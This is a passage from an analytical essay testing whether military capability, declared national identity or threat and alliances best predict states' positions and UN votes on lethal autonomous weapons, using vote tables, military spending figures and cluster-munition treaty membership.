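Support for a ban is a different outcome from a vote in the Assembly. About 30 countries supported a ban at the time of the study. In March 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) counted 96 countries that had given their views in a multilateral forum since 2013, and fewer than ten that firmly opposed negotiating a treaty. More than half of the 96 therefore fell in between. A model of support for a ban groups these countries with Russia as non-supporters. But positions divided much more evenly than votes do. Guessing that none of the 96 countries supported a ban would have been right for about 69 per cent of them, so a good theory had more room to improve on the guess.

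The number of supporters also depended on the counting method. The Non-Aligned Movement, which the campaign credits with 125 member states, had called for a ban since 2018, but only about 30 countries had done so in their own name. Counting every member of the movement as a supporter gives roughly four times as many as counting only countries that made a national statement. The larger count would include India and Iran, both of which abstained in 2024.

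A dataset with one entry per state also cannot show whether governments change their positions when their capabilities change. Rosendorf has not since repeated the test on the Assembly votes, judging by *Publications by Dr Ondřej Rosendorf*, a list from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH that runs to 2025. His later work in this field is mostly survey experiments on public attitudes.

In a passage shared on social media and collected by Altmetric, Rosendorf warns, based on the study, that an "asymmetry in preferences" will make it "exceedingly difficult" to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. South Korea has since voted for the Assembly's resolutions, but those resolutions contain no prohibition.

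Rosendorf's master's thesis, *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), forecast how the talks would end. He estimated states' preferences from the content of their statements and identified the median preference, with as many states preferring stricter rules as looser ones. He concluded that the most likely result was a moderately binding form of regulation, such as a framework convention or a moratorium. Eight years later, states have agreed on neither. The median preference tends to win under majority voting, but the CCW decides by consensus, which gives the least willing state more influence than the median one. If the least willing states are also among the most capable, capability may explain the outcome of the talks better than it explains most participants' positions.

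### The IIIT Delhi report

Soni (2022), in *Predictors of countries' positions on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a report for the Indian technical university IIIT Delhi, tested six factors against countries' positions on banning the weapons. Only military requirements and technical capability had a statistically significant correlation with position. Domestic development of the weapons, ethics and human rights, public opinion, and the potential for trade in the weapons did not. Soni then used the two significant factors in a multiple linear regression to predict the positions of countries that had not declared one.

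A non-significant correlation does not show that a factor has no effect, so these results are weaker evidence for capability and against values than they appear. Fewer than a hundred countries had given their views by 2020, and a moderate effect can easily go undetected in a sample of that size. Rosendorf did find an effect of humanitarian orientation, so the answer may depend on how researchers measure values. A government's domestic human rights record is a poor guide to its disarmament policy if, for example, repressive governments without an arms industry readily support bans on weapons they could never build.

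The result for public opinion may also reflect how little opinion varies between countries. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents in every country supported fully autonomous lethal force less than any of the five other military uses of AI it described. The Chinese, German and US governments still took different positions in the 2025 committee vote. Public opinion that is much the same everywhere cannot predict differences between states, although it may still limit what governments do.

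Domestic development of the weapons had no significant correlation with position. This is the most surprising result for the capability argument, because states already building them should have the most to lose. Perhaps too few states were known to be building them for a correlation to show up, or secrecy hid some programmes. "Military requirements", one of the two significant results, is also ambiguous. A state may need a weapon because it has a dangerous neighbour, in which case the result supports the threat explanation at least as much as the capability explanation.

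The regression is linear, so it treats the step from opposition to indecision as the same size as the step from indecision to support. Its variables were chosen because they correlate with position in the same countries used to fit the model, so it looks more accurate than it will be on new countries. Soni also used it to predict the positions of countries that had stayed silent, and these may differ systematically from countries that spoke.

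### The fifteen largest military spenders

Because both studies predate the Assembly's votes, a simple test on the votes themselves is useful. Suppose a forecaster in 2024 predicted that the fifteen states with the largest military budgets would not vote yes and that all other states would. The table shows those fifteen, using figures from SIPRI (2025), some of which are estimates. The same fifteen topped SIPRI's ranking for 2023, so the forecaster could have identified them before the vote.

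| State | Military spending, 2024 (US$ billion) | Share of GDP (%) | Assembly vote, 2024 | First Committee vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 997 | 3.4 | Yes | No |
| China | 314 | 1.7 | Abstained | Abstained |
| Russia | 149 | 7.1 | No | No |
| Germany | 88.5 | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |
| India | 86.1 | 1.9 | Abstained | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 81.8 | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 80.3 | 7.3 | Abstained | Abstained |
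| Ukraine | 64.7 | 34 | Abstained | Did not vote |
| France | 64.7 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 55.3 | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | 47.6 | 2.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | 46.5 | 8.8 | Abstained | No |
| Poland | 38.0 | 4.2 | Abstained | Abstained |
| Italy | 38.0 | 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | 33.8 | 1.9 | Yes | Yes |

Seven of the fifteen states voted no or abstained in 2024, so the prediction was wrong for the other eight. It also missed eleven other states that voted no or abstained, including Iran and Türkiye. That makes 19 errors in 184 votes, one more than if the forecaster had predicted "yes" for every state.

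The rule does much better when judged by the share of each group that voted no or abstained. That share was 47 per cent among the big spenders and 7 per cent among the other 169 voting states. The gap is unlikely to be chance, because fifteen states drawn at random from the 184 would include seven or more of the eighteen that voted no or abstained only about once in ten thousand draws. The pattern continued in the 2025 committee vote, when six of the fourteen big spenders taking part voted no or abstained, compared with seven of the other 155 states. Even so, the rule made 15 errors that year and the blind guess made 13.

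The cut-off of fifteen is arbitrary. A forecaster who picked only the eight largest spenders would have made 16 errors in 2024, two fewer than the blind guess, and 12 in 2025, one fewer. But choosing the cut-off that gives the fewest errors fits the rule to the results, so an improvement this small means little.

The last three columns of the table show a pattern that total spending does not explain. None of the five states that spent more than 4 per cent of GDP on their armed forces (Israel, Poland, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine) voted yes in 2024. Of the other ten, all but China and India did. A government that spends a large share of GDP on its armed forces is usually fighting or expects to fight, so the big-spender rule may work partly because it identifies states under threat. The pattern does not hold for every state that spends heavily, however. Algeria, which is not in the table,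 spent about 8 per cent of GDP and voted yes.

The size of a military budget also cannot explain why the three largest spenders voted three different ways in 2024. Bode et al. (2023) compared the three countries' pursuit of autonomous weapons with their conduct in the Geneva talks. They found differing approaches, which they thought made agreement harder in a forum that needs consensus.

### Other ways to measure capability

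Military spending is a rough measure of a state's ability to build autonomous weapons. It includes soldiers' pay and pensions, and figures in US dollars understate what a budget buys in a country with low wages. SIPRI also gives no figure for North Korea.

Arms exports are a better guide to a state's defence industry. They would distinguish Israel, which sells advanced weapons, from Saudi Arabia, which mostly buys them. But exports reflect past success with tanks, ships and aircraft, and a country that makes many drones for its own army may export few of them.

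A list of known autonomous systems measures the relevant capability more directly. In 2017 SIPRI researchers catalogued some 380 weapons and military robots with autonomous functions. Many were older defensive systems, so a state could appear in the catalogue without having any stake in the newer weapons. The catalogue also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) names seven countries reportedly investing in autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

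The next table applies the same test to three of these measures. The exporters are the ten largest in SIPRI's figures for 2020 to 2024: the United States, France, Russia, China, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Israel, Spain and South Korea. An error is a state that the rule places on the wrong side.

| States predicted to withhold a yes | Withheld in 2024, group and others | Errors in 2024 (blind guess: 18) | Withheld in 2025 committee, group and others | Errors in 2025 (blind guess: 13) |
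|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen largest military spenders | 7 of 15; 11 of 169 | 19 | 6 of 14; 7 of 155 | 15 |
| Ten largest arms exporters | 3 of 10; 15 of 174 | 22 | 4 of 10; 9 of 159 | 15 |
| Seven reported builders (Carnegie Endowment) | 4 of 7; 14 of 177 | 17 | 5 of 7; 8 of 162 | 10 |

Arms exports predict votes least accurately, mainly because western European exporters voted yes. The list of reported builders predicts them most accurately and is better than the blind guess in both years. This fits the capability argument better than Soni's result for domestic development did. The list came out in August 2024, so the votes could not have influenced it.

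Seven states are very few, though, and the Carnegie paper presents them as examples, so another author might have added France or India. Ukraine is missing even though the paper mentions its Saker Scout drone among weapons that may already operate with some autonomy. The same passage mentions Gospel, an Israeli decision-support system that the definition agreed in September 2026 would leave out. Reports of weapons programmes may also concentrate on states that journalists and campaigners already regard as opponents of a treaty.

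The list of reported builders also adds little to what the voting record predicts. Predicting that each state would vote in 2025 as it had in 2024 produced nine errors. The only reported builders that voted yes in 2024 were South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Predicting that these three would not vote yes in 2025 corrects the error on the United States but creates two new ones, because South Korea and the United Kingdom voted yes again. The American administration changed between the two votes while the country's arsenal changed little, so capability can at most explain why the United States was a likely candidate to move.

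### Whether cheap drones have spread the capability

The war in Ukraine has weakened an assumption behind all these measures, that autonomous weapons belong to rich states with advanced industries. Jungherr and colleagues note that by 2026 autonomous drones and ground robots were giving Ukraine a tactical advantage. Ukraine now makes drones by the million, many of them from inexpensive commercial parts. A human pilot still flies most of them, but jamming can cut the radio link, which gives an army a strong reason to let the drone complete the attack by itself.

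Poorer states may have more reason than rich ones to use simple autonomous weapons, because they cannot afford the aircraft and missiles that could do the same job. If so, the number of states with nothing to lose from a ban is shrinking, and if military capability decides positions, support for rules will shrink too.

The Assembly votes do not show this happening, as the share of yes votes has stayed steady. One possible reason is that the texts constrain states so little that a state could start building autonomous weapons and still vote yes. Another is that rebels and terrorist groups can also get cheap autonomous weapons, and a government that fears these groups has something to gain from controls even if it wants the weapons for its own army.

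Developing countries do not all support a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* describes several that hesitate over limits or oppose binding rules, and concludes that a country's geopolitical situation shapes its approach more than membership of the Global South does. This weakens the version of the argument in The Quint, which treats the developing world as one camp. It matters less for a version based on each state's own arsenal and industry, since a developing country can have a large army and a growing drone industry.

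### The same group with different members

The campaign's 2020 list provides a final check because it records opposition to a treaty, the outcome the argument is about. It names eight firm opponents: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Seven of them are among the fifteen largest military spenders, and Türkiye ranks seventeenth. Almost all the firm opposition therefore came from states with large military budgets, a much closer match than the one between spending and votes on the resolutions.

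Seven of the fifteen opposed a treaty in 2020 and seven did not vote yes in 2024, but only Israel and Russia were in both groups. Australia, France, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a treaty in 2020 and voted yes in 2024, while China, India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine were not on the campaign's list and abstained. Part of the difference arises because a government could oppose a treaty and still vote for consultations. But capability cannot explain why the United Kingdom did so and Israel did not.

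Of the fifteen states, only Germany, Italy and Japan were absent from the 2020 list and voted yes in both 2024 and 2025. None of the capability measures separates them from the other twelve. Germany spends more on its military than the United Kingdom, and Italy exports more arms than Israel. All three were defeated in the Second World War and have postwar constitutions that reject aggressive war. With only three states, this shared history could be a coincidence, but in these cases a state's description of itself might predict its position better than its military budget does.

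## The case that declared identity decides

Germany, Italy and Japan adopted their postwar constitutions long before the debate on autonomous weapons began. If those texts help predict how the three governments vote now, it is probably because a government's idea of its own country affects what it wants from a negotiation.

Constructivists, one school of international relations scholars, hold that a state's declared identity decides its positions in general. They say officials begin with a picture of their country as a great power, a mediator or a loyal ally, and use it to judge which outcomes count as gains. Rationalists, their usual opponents, treat a state's interests as a product of its power and security, and expect governments to profess whatever values suit those interests. If two states have similar arsenals and similar neighbours but different self-images, constructivists expect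 them to want different rules, while rationalists expect them to want the same ones.

### National role conceptions

In 1970 the political scientist K. J. Holsti categorized "national role conceptions", meaning leaders' beliefs about the functions their state ought to perform in the world. He read speeches, press conferences and radio broadcasts by the leaders of 71 states from 1965 to 1967 and found 17 roles, including regional leader, mediator, faithful ally, anti-imperialist agent and isolate. The average state claimed 4.6 roles, while the United States claimed eight and Ivory Coast none. *Role Theory and Foreign Policy* (Thies, 2009) reviews this study and the research that followed it.

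Later researchers linked roles to particular decisions, and several of their results favour the identity argument. Marijke Breuning found that Dutch legislators described their country as an activist and British legislators described theirs as a power broker, and that the Netherlands gave more foreign aid. Glenn Chafetz and colleagues compared Belarus and Ukraine, which both inherited nuclear weapons from the Soviet Union. Belarus claimed no role that called for such weapons and gave them up easily. Ukraine at first saw itself as a great power like France, but abandoned both the role and the weapons when other states made their expectations clear. The Ukrainian case supports the argument less than the Belarusian one, because Ukraine changed its role under pressure, and that change may have resulted from the decision to give up the weapons rather than caused it.

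Michael Grossman's work on Russia addresses UN votes most directly. He identified eleven roles that Russian leaders claimed after the Soviet collapse and sorted them into cooperative and uncooperative ones. Cooperative roles peaked in 1995, then uncooperative ones became dominant, and Russia's UN voting changed to match. Grossman concludes that the change in roles caused the change in votes. But a government that has fallen out with the West will probably change its speeches and its votes at about the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

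Other findings in Thies's review make roles look less promising as predictors. Christer Jönsson and Ulf Westerlund coded General Assembly debates from 1946 to 1975 and found that the United States and the Soviet Union claimed largely the same roles, including promoter of universal values, regional protector and supporter of liberation. Naomi Bailin Wish analysed speeches by 29 leaders from 17 states and found that a country's size, economic development and level of democracy affected the roles its leaders claimed. If power helps to shape the identity a state declares, even an identity that predicted votes perfectly might only reflect the effect of power.

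Most states claim four or five roles at once, so a researcher who already knows how a state voted can usually find one that fits. Poland, for example, could be described as a faithful ally of Washington or as a supporter of the European Union's commitment to international law, and one of these roles would have suited almost any vote it cast.

Japan's case shows that a prediction can depend heavily on which statements a researcher codes. Amy Catalinac examined 536 statements by members of Japan's parliament about the country's role. The idea of Japan as a "peace state" was dominant at the time of the first Gulf War but not the second, which helps explain why Japan declined to join the first intervention. The constitution was the same both times, so founding documents may be too stable to predict a change of policy. Leaders' latest speeches, however, are so close to the policy that they may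 simply announce it.

### Russia as a great power

Anna Nadibaidze, whose work Creutz draws on, collected Russia's written papers and recorded speeches on autonomous weapons in the CCW from the first informal meeting in 2014 to March 2022. By then, Russia had opposed a treaty, a new protocol, a political declaration and even a code of conduct. Nadibaidze asked whether Russia's view of itself as a great power helped to explain this opposition.

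Her evidence for the identity predates the talks. Russia's National Security Concept of 2000 listed strengthening the country as a great power in a multipolar world, one with several centres of influence, among its national interests. From this and later documents she draws two beliefs, that no single power should dominate the world and that the other great powers must treat Russia as an equal. She finds both beliefs in the Geneva statements. Russia objected to any definition that would sort weapons into good and bad according to the preferences of one group of states. It agreed that people should control weapons but wanted each state to decide how, and it warned that "meaningful" control was a subjective standard that some governments could use for their own purposes.

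Nadibaidze also argues against the capability explanation. Analysts generally rate Russia's AI research well behind that of the United States and China, and a state that expects to lose a race has a reason to want limits on the leaders. Russia has opposed limits anyway. A rationalist could answer that Russia cannot check whether its rivals would comply, or that it expects to do better with cheap weapons in the field than its research standing suggests. Russia's statements cannot rule out either answer, and Nadibaidze does not say they can. Nadibaidze presents identity as a guide to Russia's position alongside its material interests, without claiming a direct causal link.

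Russia has used similar language about other weapons. In 2017 the head of its delegation called the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty banning bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives, a "politicized document" that protected the military advantages of certain states. This makes it less likely that Russia invented the complaint to defend its autonomous weapons.

However, the same identity does not lead other states to the same position. In October 2024, the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies jointly endorsed a multipolar world order at a summit in Kazan, Russia. About six weeks later, Russia voted against the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, China and India abstained, and Brazil and South Africa voted for it.

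### American and Chinese self-images

Scholars have compared the military strategy papers of the United States and China with each country's CCW submissions. They looked for national visions of the future that technology is supposed to bring about, and for the effect of those visions on how each country defines an autonomous weapon.

American papers describe the United States as a leading power that must restore its shrinking technological lead to deter its rivals. Chinese papers used to describe China as a weaker country that would concentrate on the few weapons its enemy feared most. More recent ones express confidence about leading in AI, but state that China will never seek hegemony and attribute instability to the United States.

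The United States and China also define autonomous weapons differently. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This includes Phalanx, an automatic gun that has defended American warships since the 1980s, so any navy would find it hard to accept a ban on the whole category. In 2018 China proposed a definition with five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely constrain China. On this reading, the broad American definition and the narrow Chinese one are both meant to keep the country's own programmes outside a treaty.

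If that is right, each country's self-image affected its wording much more than its position. Neither China nor the United States supports a complete ban. The strategy papers don't help explain the votes either, since China abstained in all three years while the United States voted yes twice and then no.

### One European identity and several positions

The European Union allows a cleaner comparison because its members have declared the same values. The Treaty on European Union commits them to human dignity, human rights and the rule of law, and under the treaty the same principles guide the union's foreign policy. In *Contested views*, Badell and Schmitt (2022) traced how members used those principles in the CCW between 2013 and 2020, drawing on official documents and seven interviews with diplomats and other officials.

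EU members agreed that international humanitarian law applies and that people must keep control over the use of force, but disagreed about whether the rules should be binding. France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which 28 countries supported. Germany saw it as a step towards a binding rule, while France saw it as the final goal. Slovenia wanted a new CCW protocol, and Austria wanted a treaty. In 2020 Poland and Hungary moved closer to the American view that existing law was enough.

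The members also disagreed about whether the EU should have a voice. In 2020 its delegation in Geneva wanted to submit a joint commentary on the eleven guiding principles, and Austria was among the countries that objected. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg preferred to work with Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand. Officials told Badell and Schmitt that an EU label on the group's proposals would have made other regions suspicious. Some governments therefore kept the EU out because they wanted a strong treaty, while others did so to protect their sovereignty over national defence.

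A text that all the members share cannot explain why they disagree. Constructivists can reply that national identities matter more than the European one, which may be true but would require researchers to measure 27 of them. They can also reply that people who hold the same norm often disagree about what it requires. Badell and Schmitt take this second view, which fits the Geneva record well. But if a commitment to human rights is compatible with a treaty, a declaration or no new rules, it does not help forecast which of these a state will choose.

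### Austria and the Global South

Badell and Schmitt explain Austria's conduct by its "self-projected identity" as a good international citizen that has helped to create and maintain the rules in most areas of disarmament. Austria's foreign ministry gives "moral, ethical, legal and humanitarian concerns" as its reasons for opposing autonomous weapons. If declared identity decides any state's position, Austria should be a good example.

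*Ethical discourses on autonomous weapon systems* (Phillips, 2025), a chapter published by Austria's defence academy, traces the country's position. In 2014 Austrian delegates asked for careful consideration of the ethical and legal problems. In 2017 they called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Austria became the first Western democracy to join the states demanding one. Phillips attributes the change to the growing development of the weapons and to frustration with the slow talks. Austria's self-image presumably changed little over those four years, so identity may explain the direction of the change but not its timing.

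The other explanations fit Austria equally well. Phillips points out that Austria is permanently neutral, belongs to no military alliance and is neither a major military power nor an important maker of robots. She concludes that it does not see autonomous weapons through its own security interests, and that this will make its ethical arguments more credible to other governments. A rationalist would say that Austria can take a principled position because it has so little to lose. Austria's position does not show whether values or interests decide, because both favor the same policy.

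Researchers can at least identify neutrality from a constitution, but comparing it with votes can easily mislead when the group is small. Austria, Cambodia, Malta and Moldova all have neutrality in their constitutional law, and all four voted yes in 2024. Since 90 per cent of voting states did the same, four states picked at random would all have voted yes about two times in three.

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist who studies the talks, treats governments of the Global South as makers of the emerging norm, while many accounts treat developing countries as recipients of rules that richer states write. Her view corrects the assumption that poorer states support a treaty only because they have no weapons to give up. Wanting a say in the rules is also a matter of status, and some of Holsti's roles from the 1960s, such as anti-imperialist agent, reflected a similar wish. But that wish does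 not predict a government's position. Brazil spoke for the 42 states that thought the draft text was ready for negotiation, while India, which is just as insistent on a voice for developing countries, wanted more deliberation.

### When identity and position come from the same speech

Values inferred from a delegation's Geneva speeches are bound to match its position, because the delegation wrote the speeches to defend that position. Nadibaidze partly avoids this problem by documenting Russia's great-power identity from strategies that go back to 2000, but her evidence that the identity guided the position still comes from the statements that set out the position. Badell and Schmitt's explanation of Austria's position by its self-projected identity is more exposed, because they support it with earlier scholarship on good international citizens and not with Austrian documents from before the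 talks. The EU treaties and the BRICS declaration are fully independent of the debate on autonomous weapons, and the identities they declare separated supporters from opponents poorly. Two cases are not many, but this result is what one would expect if the better fit elsewhere came partly from using statements that defend a position to explain it.

Studying a single country causes a further problem. An explanation of why Russia opposes a treaty may be entirely right without showing researchers what to look for in other countries. For that, the study would have to include states that make the same claims about themselves but vote differently.

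### What a fair test would require

Constitutions and foreign-policy white papers could serve as independent sources for a fair test, but not every state publishes a white paper, and constitutions rarely change. Speeches in the General Debate, which opens the General Assembly's session each autumn, are a better source because most governments give one every year. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data*, collected these speeches into a single body of text. They argue that states face less outside pressure in the debate than in a vote, where aid donors and voting blocs can influence them. A spokesperson for Germany's mission told them that the speeches were "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a UN member.

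Speeches and votes can diverge considerably, which makes a test possible. *Disunited Nations* (2018), which combines the two kinds of evidence, gives the example of Greece and Turkey in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus. Their hostility was plain in their General Debate speeches but not in their votes.

The researcher would next remove any passage about autonomous weapons and write rules for recognising each role. Two people would then code the speeches separately without knowing how the states voted. The researcher would also have to remove country names and other obvious clues, because anyone who follows the subject knows how Russia votes.

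The two coders will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. Suppose each coder labels 70 per cent of states "humanitarian" and they agree on 85 per cent of all states. Coders labelling at random in those proportions would agree on 58 per cent, so kappa is 0.27 divided by 0.42, or about 0.64. A much lower figure would mean that the role assigned to a state depended largely on who was coding it.

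Finally, the researcher would publish a prediction for each state before the vote and compare the errors with those of simpler forecasts, such as assuming that every state will vote yes or that each will repeat its last vote. Those forecasts are already hard to improve on for Assembly votes. It would be better to predict which CCW parties support moving to negotiations. In September 2026, 70 of the 128 parties did, so guessing "yes" for every party would have been right only 55 per cent of the time.

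No study seems to have done all this for autonomous weapons. Grossman connected roles to UN votes, but for Russia alone. Stephen Walker scored the roles Holsti had found by their attitude to the two superpowers, then compared the scores with a separate record of how each state behaved towards those powers. This kept words and conduct apart, as a fair test should, but Walker's study concerned the Cold War. The studies by Rosendorf and Soni disagreed about whether humanitarian values matter, but did not test declared identity.

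### Cluster munitions as a substitute test

Membership of the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows a rougher test on the existing votes. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025) describes the humanitarian case for the treaty, which is that the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and that many of the small bombs fail to explode on landing and go on killing people for years. Governments that joined accepted that case, at least formally, and most members joined before the talks on autonomous weapons began. Membership can only stand in for a humanitarian identity, because it records what a state did and not what it says about itself, but it does not come from speeches about autonomous weapons.

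The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Universalization Status by Region* (2025) lists 111 parties in April 2025. There were 112 at the time of the December 2024 vote, because Lithuania's withdrawal took effect only in March 2025. Four of these (the Cook Islands, the Holy See, Niue and Palestine) have no vote in the General Assembly, and another five did not vote that day. The 184 states that voted were therefore 103 parties and 81 non-parties.

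Eighteen states voted no or abstained. Three of them, Fiji, Lithuania and Nicaragua, were parties to the treaty, and all three abstained. The other 15 were outside the treaty. The eighteen included 3 per cent of the parties and 19 per cent of the non-parties. If membership had no connection with the vote, the chance of finding three or fewer parties among the eighteen would be about 4 in 10,000. All twelve states that had signed the treaty but not ratified it voted yes.

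The pattern is similar in other years. Three of the fifteen states that voted no or abstained in the 2023 Assembly vote were parties (Madagascar, Mali and Niger), and South Sudan was about to become one. Two of the thirteen that did so in 2025 were parties (Burundi and Nicaragua). None of the eight states that voted no or abstained in all three Assembly votes belongs to the treaty, and Nicaragua is the only party to have done so more than once.

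Membership alone predicts individual votes poorly. Predicting that every non-party would vote no or abstain in 2024 would have produced 69 errors, compared with 18 for the blind guess, because most non-parties also voted yes. Membership is more useful when combined with military spending. The table shows how many states in each group voted no or abstained in 2024.

| Voting states | Parties to the cluster munitions treaty | Non-parties |
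|---|---|---|
| Fifteen largest military spenders | 0 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| All others | 3 of 97 | 8 of 72 |

The six large spenders in the treaty are Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Of the nine outside it, only South Korea and the United States voted yes. Membership therefore separates Germany from Poland and the United Kingdom from Israel, which none of the capability measures could do.

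A forecaster who predicted that every state except large spenders outside the treaty would vote yes would have made 13 errors in 2024, five fewer than the blind guess. In the 2025 committee vote, the same rule would have made nine, four fewer than the blind guess and as many as a forecast that every state would repeat its last vote. It would also have predicted the American switch to a no, but only because it had wrongly predicted one the year before. The rule was easy to find once the votes were known, so these figures probably overstate how well it would do on a new vote.

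### Why capability also affects treaty membership

None of this shows that humanitarian identity produced the votes. Joining the treaty required almost no sacrifice from a country that owned no cluster munitions, but a substantial one from a country that expected to need them. Russia and Ukraine have not joined, and both used the weapons in 2024 and 2025. The United States, which has not joined either, announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Human Rights Watch. A government preparing for a large land war has reasons to keep cluster munitions and to want autonomous weapons, so the war it expects could explain both its absence from the treaty and its vote in the Assembly.

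Capability cannot fully explain who joined, since France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom had stockpiles and destroyed them. But these five and Australia are all allies of the United States, and none shares a land border with a military rival, whereas India, Israel, Poland, South Korea and Ukraine, all large spenders outside the treaty, each do. The contrast in the table might therefore reflect how safe a government feels as much as what it values.

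Joining the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions was also a very similar decision to the one states now face on autonomous weapons. Governments negotiated the convention outside the CCW after talks there had stalled, with campaigners pressing for a ban and the largest military powers staying away. A state's choice in 2008 may predict its position now because the two decisions are alike, just as one General Assembly vote predicts the next. Attributing both choices to "identity" adds nothing unless separate evidence shows that the identity exists.

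Lithuania's votes are a small reason not to read too much into membership. The country abstained in 2024, while it was still a party, and voted yes in committee in November 2025, after it had left.

### Public opinion

Citizens' views might be a more direct measure of national values than foreign ministry statements, but they vary too little between countries to predict much. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

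The one fully autonomous weapon in the survey was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Average support for it fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. The British government voted yes in 2024 and 2025, as did the German and Italian governments, whose publics viewed the weapon more favourably. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a question about a system that attacks might well have produced more opposition.

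China is the one country where opinion and policy seem to match. Respondents there and in Taiwan were consistently more supportive of military AI, and China abstained in every Assembly vote. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* describes a separate experiment in which Rosendorf and three colleagues surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany and the United States, varying what they told them about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Respondents in all four countries reacted similarly to this information, but support was higher in China. Opinion differed less among the other three countries, yet in 2025 Brazil and Germany voted for the resolution and the United States voted against it.

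Public opinion also depends on the circumstances a survey describes. Phillips cites American research in which most respondents would accept autonomous weapons under some conditions, particularly to protect American troops. This suggests a government could find public support for either position by choosing which situation to emphasise.

Organised groups may have more influence on state positions than general public opinion does. In 2018 the Belgian parliament asked its government to work for a binding ban on weapons that lack human control over targeting, and Badell and Schmitt name Belgium as the EU country where campaigners had the most influence on the official position. Germany funded an international panel of experts on autonomous weapons and held conferences. In France, the defence ministry led the debate and civil society was largely absent, which may help to explain why the French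 and German positions diverged after the two countries proposed the same declaration.

Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people trusted the major powers to behave responsibly. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, respondents who distrusted Russia were more willing to accept military AI. The effect was small, about a twentieth of a point on the seven-point scale for each point of distrust. All four governments voted for the Assembly's resolution in 2024.

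## The case that threat, alliances and voting groups decide

A government that expects an invasion may resist limits on a weapon it does not yet own, even though it would rather nobody used that weapon. A government that relies on a stronger ally may avoid votes that embarrass the ally, and a government with no settled view may vote with its region. In each case the state's position depends mainly on its relations with other states, and less on its arsenal or declared values.

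### The eastern European abstentions

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania at first sided with the majority. In October 2022 they were among the 70 states, including Germany, Ireland and Mexico, behind the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), delivered in the First Committee. The following year they did not oppose the first General Assembly resolution, and neither did Poland, Romania or Ukraine. All six abstained when the Assembly voted again in December 2024.

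Fear of Russia is a plausible reason. Alexander Blanchard describes the military appeal of autonomous weapons in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. They can in theory keep working when the signal to an operator fails, they may make up for a shortage of frontline soldiers, and an army can afford to lose them if they are cheap. These advantages matter most to a country with far fewer people than its likely attacker.

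The threat explanation is an inference from geography, because none of the six gave this reason, or any other, in its own name. Reaching Critical Will's record of the 2024 committee session lists ten delegations that explained their votes on the text. The American delegation spoke for a group of states, which may have included some of the six. Blanchard of SIPRI points out that governments leave much of what shapes their positions unsaid at the UN, because speaking time is short, national policymaking is confidential and negotiators omit things deliberately.

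The wording of the resolution suggests another motive. The 2024 text set up consultations in New York, outside the CCW, and the committee voted separately on 19 of its paragraphs. Operative paragraphs 7 to 11 each drew 18 to 20 abstentions, while no other operative paragraph drew more than 12. Those five probably contained the arrangements for the consultations, and Russia voted against all of them, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). India also abstained on the whole text. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster 79 UNGA First Committee* (2024) said that the expert group in Geneva was already dealing with the full range of concerns, and the eastern Europeans may have agreed.

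Their later votes fit that reading. The 2025 text did not provide for new consultations, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted for it in committee. Poland abstained again and Ukraine did not vote. Russia was fighting in Ukraine throughout these years, so the war alone cannot explain why the Baltic states accepted one text, abstained on the next and accepted the one after that.

But Latvia, Lithuania and Romania still abstained in 2025 on the paragraph in which the UN General Assembly looked ahead to negotiations. Fear of Russia could therefore explain a lasting reluctance about a treaty, and whether that reluctance affected the final vote could depend on the wording of each year's resolution. Poland's vote in October 2026 cannot be inferred from the total of 163 in favour.

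### Leaving the landmine and cluster munitions treaties

Several states near Russia have also responded to the threat by withdrawing from weapons treaties. Lithuania was the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, followed by Finland in July and Poland in August. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had recommended withdrawing in March, citing a growing military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus. Russia has never joined the landmine treaty. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty, although a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

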